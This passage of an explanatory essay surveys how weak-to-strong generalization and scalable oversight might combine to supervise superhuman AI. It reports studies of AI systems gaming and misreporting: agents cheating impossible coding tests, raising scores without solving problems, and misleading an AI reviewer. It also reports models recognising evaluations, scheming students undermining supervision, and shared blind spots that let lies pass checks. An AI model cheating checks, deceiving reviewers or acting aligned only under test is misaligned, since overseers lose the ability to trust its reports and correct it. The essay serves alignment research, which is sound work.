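The method also kept only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, so it needed an answer key. The method would be more relevant to Leike's problem if people could recognize a helpful critique without the key.

### A capable supervisor and a large gap

A supervisor capable enough for oversight is rarely much weaker than the student, a practical obstacle that Radhakrishnan and co-authors described in 2023 and that most of these experiments ran into. Sang and colleagues dropped GPT-2 from their oversight tests, and Lang and colleagues ruled it out from the start. Their students therefore had about four times and twice as many parameters as their supervisors, respectively, a far smaller gap than the largest that Burns and colleagues had studied.

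Newer models have only partly eased the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, yet the weaker model could use the stronger one's critiques. A judge can now be capable in general and still be much weaker than the critic on a particular task. However, Qwen3-4B, a far better model than GPT-2, gained nothing from debate on code or math, so researchers still can't expect a very weak supervisor to make good use of a critic.

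People may be better suited to judging debates than small models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised individual human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

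So experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much oversight would help people. But 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two answers, and the experiment was designed so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues did not train a student on the human verdicts, so it is unknown whether a strong model would generalize well from them.

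Almost all the training experiments used oversight to improve the labels or rewards. None tested W2SG on the pieces of a decomposed task, divided tasks between the two methods, or used one method to check the other. They also relied on short tasks with known answers. The main exception was the chat preferences, where the models performed at chance. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and the long work records of coding agents among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, but their experiment covers only math.

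## Whether the result can be trusted on tasks nobody can check

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answers and could score the student against them. Leike's plan eventually needs these methods for questions nobody can answer, such as whether a new model would still behave well if it had more power. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he writes that using W2SG on such questions means taking a "leap of faith on generalization". Developers would have data on how the method performs on other tasks, and perhaps a few very expensive checks on the task itself. A superhuman model should also be able to tell when its developers are taking this leap, and Leike calls that moment "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

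Leike says he is not a fan of the leap. Developers can avoid it by using one method to check the other, as in two of his eight combinations, or by limiting W2SG to reducing the number of labels that scalable oversight needs. Saving labels is probably the safer use, because people can still review a sample of the model's judgments with AI help.

### Catching a consistent liar

Leike more broadly proposes adding checks until lying becomes too difficult. He treats many alignment techniques as tests of whether a model's claims are consistent with something else. If a model claims a program is safe to run, developers can ask again in different words, in a session where the model can't see its first answer. They can have another copy criticize the program, or split the program into parts and ask about each one. They can also compare the claim with the judgment of a copy trained with W2SG on human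 labels, or look inside the model for signs that it represents the program as dangerous.

Leike argues that a model that passes every check is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and that each new check raises the ability needed to lie consistently. Developers therefore need only enough checks to put consistent lying beyond their best model's ability, and don't have to make lying impossible.

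A third possibility is that the model is consistent but wrong. If it learned from its training labels that a certain kind of bug doesn't matter, it will give that answer however people phrase the question, and so will its copies. Checks that compare a model with itself are better at catching lies than at catching mistakes like this.

How much the checks add also depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a lie has a 50% chance of passing any one check. If five checks fail independently, the lie passes all of them about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they all have the same weakness, it passes all of them 50% of the time, and the last four checks add nothing. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one lie in ten exploits a blind spot that every check shares, and each check independently catches half of the rest. Five checks then let through about 13% of lies, and ten still let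 through about 10%.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, to find out which techniques share weaknesses. Weak-to-strong generalization was exposed to six of the conditions, all except a high cost of use. Ordinary RLHF was exposed to five of the same six, so weak-to-strong generalization adds little protection to the method it is supposed to improve on.

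Debate was also exposed to five of the six failure conditions: a sudden jump in AI capabilities, collusion between AI systems, tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to do, dangerous generalization from training, and emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. The exception was deception, because theoretical results suggest that an honest debater can expose a dishonest one. Debate would therefore protect against one of the most worrying failures of W2SG, but the two methods would be far from independent. Dung and Mai think debate combines better with representation engineering, an interpretability method that reads and alters a model's internal activations. Dangerous generalization is the only failure they clearly assign to both debate and representation engineering. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and a count of shared conditions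 can't show how likely each one is.

### Three assumptions behind the plan

Burns and colleagues warned that the assumptions behind their alignment plan were not necessarily valid. One is that pretrained base models will be highly intelligent but lack long-term goals, so they won't be deceptive before alignment training starts. This has held up fairly well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted in late 2025 from an internal Anthropic document, puts the chance of a catastrophic problem from pretraining alone at 1–5%, down from its author's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

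However, developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The same author gave a higher estimate, 20–25%, for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward a model for gaining resources and power. Developers had done little of this training when the essay appeared, but the author saw the field moving toward it. If developers apply W2SG to a model that has already had such training, the assumption about base models no longer helps.

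Burns and colleagues also assume that a concept such as honesty, once W2SG has brought it out, either survives heavy optimization or needs only light optimization. The general record of reward models is discouraging. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between a reward model's score and the true quality of the output grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but with diminishing returns. Reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once researchers trained another model against them. A high PGR on a fixed test set therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimize against.

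W2SG reward models can have trouble even when no agent is trying to get high scores from them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested them on preference data from sources they had not trained on. One student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points on its own dataset but by only 0.5 on another. A student trained with the confidence term had a PGR above 15 on its own dataset, mostly because the gap was tiny, and still scored 0.4 points below its supervisor on new data. A penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on new data.

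The most encouraging result comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which trained a reward model without human labels and then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. So a reward model can remain useful under a realistic amount of optimization without good human labels. But this reward model was trained on labels that a model had generated for itself, not on labels from a weaker supervisor, and people could still judge the assistant's work.

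The plan's third important assumption is that the transition to superintelligence will be gradual. Dung and Mai point out that a large jump between two generations of models could leave the older one too weak to supervise the newer one. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that progress toward an automated researcher looks pretty continuous, so developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he warns that automated research could speed up AI progress and leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

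### Misbehavior that the supervisor can't see

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for misbehavior that a weak supervisor would miss. They trained student models on a weak model's judgments about which replies were harmless, while adding a second training goal that conflicted with the first. The second goal directly rewarded harmful choices in one version and rewarded helpfulness in a more realistic one.

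The researchers then looked at cases that a student had judged correctly without the conflicting goal but got wrong with it. They counted how many of these had an answer that the strong model knew and the weak one didn't, treating confidence above 75% as knowledge. Such errors appeared in almost every experiment and made up a larger share when the gap between the models was larger. Training through an intermediate model only partly reduced the problem.

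Yang and colleagues call this deception, but it doesn't require intent. When a supervisor is unsure, its label is close to 50%, which gives the student almost no information about which reply is better, so the competing goal can easily determine the outcome. This is still a problem for W2SG because the errors are concentrated where the supervisor is least able to notice them.

A model that recognizes tests could produce the same pattern on purpose. Leike reports that Anthropic found early signs of such awareness and estimated its effect by examining the models' internals. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, the company found a dataset that caused much of the awareness and removed it. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness played a minor part compared with the real progress in alignment. His conclusion covers Anthropic's models up to the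 end of 2025, and he said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a more worried view of what comes next. Misaligned models had so far been easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their bad reasoning in full, but models were getting better at recognizing evaluations. This could weaken most of the checks on Leike's list at once, because they rely on what a model says or does. Interpretability may be affected less. The essay argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

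### Ruling out a scheming student

A scheming model covertly pursues a hidden goal. To test whether a supervision method would work on one, Radhakrishnan and co-authors describe a contest between two teams. The red team builds copies of the model that try to undermine the method. The blue team has to use those copies and show that the method still works.

One commenter on their post expected that no weak-to-strong generalization technique could pass such a test, but that some scalable oversight techniques could. The commenter therefore considered oversight a more reliable way to handle models that misbehave whenever they think nobody can tell. This seems right for ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, because the red team can build a student that agrees with people on everything they can label and misbehaves on everything else, and the labels would not reveal it. Oversight at least gives people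 new evidence about each output, such as a critique.

Radhakrishnan and co-authors think the contest is probably too harsh on W2SG techniques that analyze a model's internals. The red team can attack these techniques only if it is free to reshape the internals, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do. They still don't see how developers could become confident that W2SG works on scheming models, but they don't consider this fatal.

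They also suggest a way to make the leap smaller. Developers could train a model, with reliable human supervision, in a field that people can check but that may be just as hard as alignment research, such as designing secure cryptography. The model would then have to generalize to a different field but not to harder problems, as it would if it were trained only on easy ones. People may understand cryptography better than alignment only because they have worked on it for longer. They acknowledge that a model can easily tell the two fields apart, so a scheming model could do honest work on cryptography and sabotage alignment research.

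*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on substitute tasks can go wrong even when no model is scheming. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They can't score such designs reliably, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests are poor measures of honesty, the model may learn to predict them without learning much about honesty. The developers also can't measure how well the skill transfers to designing experiments, because they can't reliably score the designs.

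Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either come to understand generalization well enough to predict it or find a better way to evaluate the real task, possibly through scalable oversight. If oversight can do this, developers could use it to check whether the generalization had worked. That is a stronger reason to combine the two methods than the hope that their contributions add up.

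Oversight also needs testing on tasks without known answers. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described one way to do this, which is to deliberately add a flaw to a model's answer. The altered version is very likely worse, so a good overseer should prefer the original, and nobody needs to know how good the original was. Leike warned that making the flaws natural is quite difficult. An overseer could catch the planted flaws and still miss the kind that models make on their own.

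### Handing over the research

Leike wrote in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic about alignment. Anthropic's best measure of alignment is automated auditing, in which one AI system puts a model in difficult scenarios, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges the model's behavior. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released six months earlier, and OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved. Fairly simple additions to the training data had cut one type of harmful behavior by AI agents to essentially zero.

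Leike wrote that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models did. Progress was much slower on hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success. Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers focused on these for much of 2025 but didn't get far. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve.

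Leike doesn't think this has to prevent automated alignment research. Parts of the field already have a score to optimize, such as performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong generalization and automated auditing for the behavior of released models. To make up for poor research taste, developers could train models on examples of good taste. They could also let models try many ideas, pick out the most interesting findings and replicate them many times. He adds that taste-based decisions take up only a small fraction of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help a lot. However, a higher score doesn't always mean progress. Anthropic's automated researchers found ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem.

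One commenter on the post replied that the main danger is errors shared by the AIs doing the research. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. People also can't set the fuzzy judgments aside and check them separately, because even a model that is only writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. If the commenter is right, replicating a result many times with the same model removes chance errors but not shared ones.

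Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, extend this argument. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that the model is safe start out even and each paper triples them. Ten independent papers would raise the odds to about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how models work, the true odds could be close to 3 to 1. Each paper could be sound given that assumption, and the overall conclusion would still be far too confident. Existing forms of debate and RRM don't handle this problem well, because they assume people can combine the separate judgments in a simple way.

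Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment, developers might deploy a dangerous model before that happens.

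Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often this would happen, but they point out that current models cut corners on tasks they can't do. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will last as tasks get harder to check.

### What automated researchers can already do

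In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on problems that researchers can already measure. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not on a hidden one. For all ten failures, their top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

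Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

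One experiment came closer to Leike's plan because the AI researcher was slightly less capable than the model it was aligning. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score to 65% on an automated audit that covered only the ten failures. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

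A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

These results support Leike's claim that AI systems can do the measurable parts of alignment research. Chen and colleagues chose problems where a benchmark measures whether a method works, and they say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also expect progress to slow on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, since each experiment would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which would cast doubt on the assumption of a gradual transition.

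*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals, one of the fuzzy parts of research. Experienced safety researchers rated AI-written proposals, and models then tried to pick the one in each pair that the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points, so most of the models can't be distinguished from guessing.

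The human results matter just as much for Leike's plan, which relies on people to recognize good research. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident ratings. It reached 77% only for comparisons with a large difference in score. Better procedures can therefore improve human labels even on a fuzzy task, but the remaining labels cover the easier comparisons, and agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right.

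A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web. More time might well improve both results. But people supervising many automated researchers would probably have even less time for each proposal.
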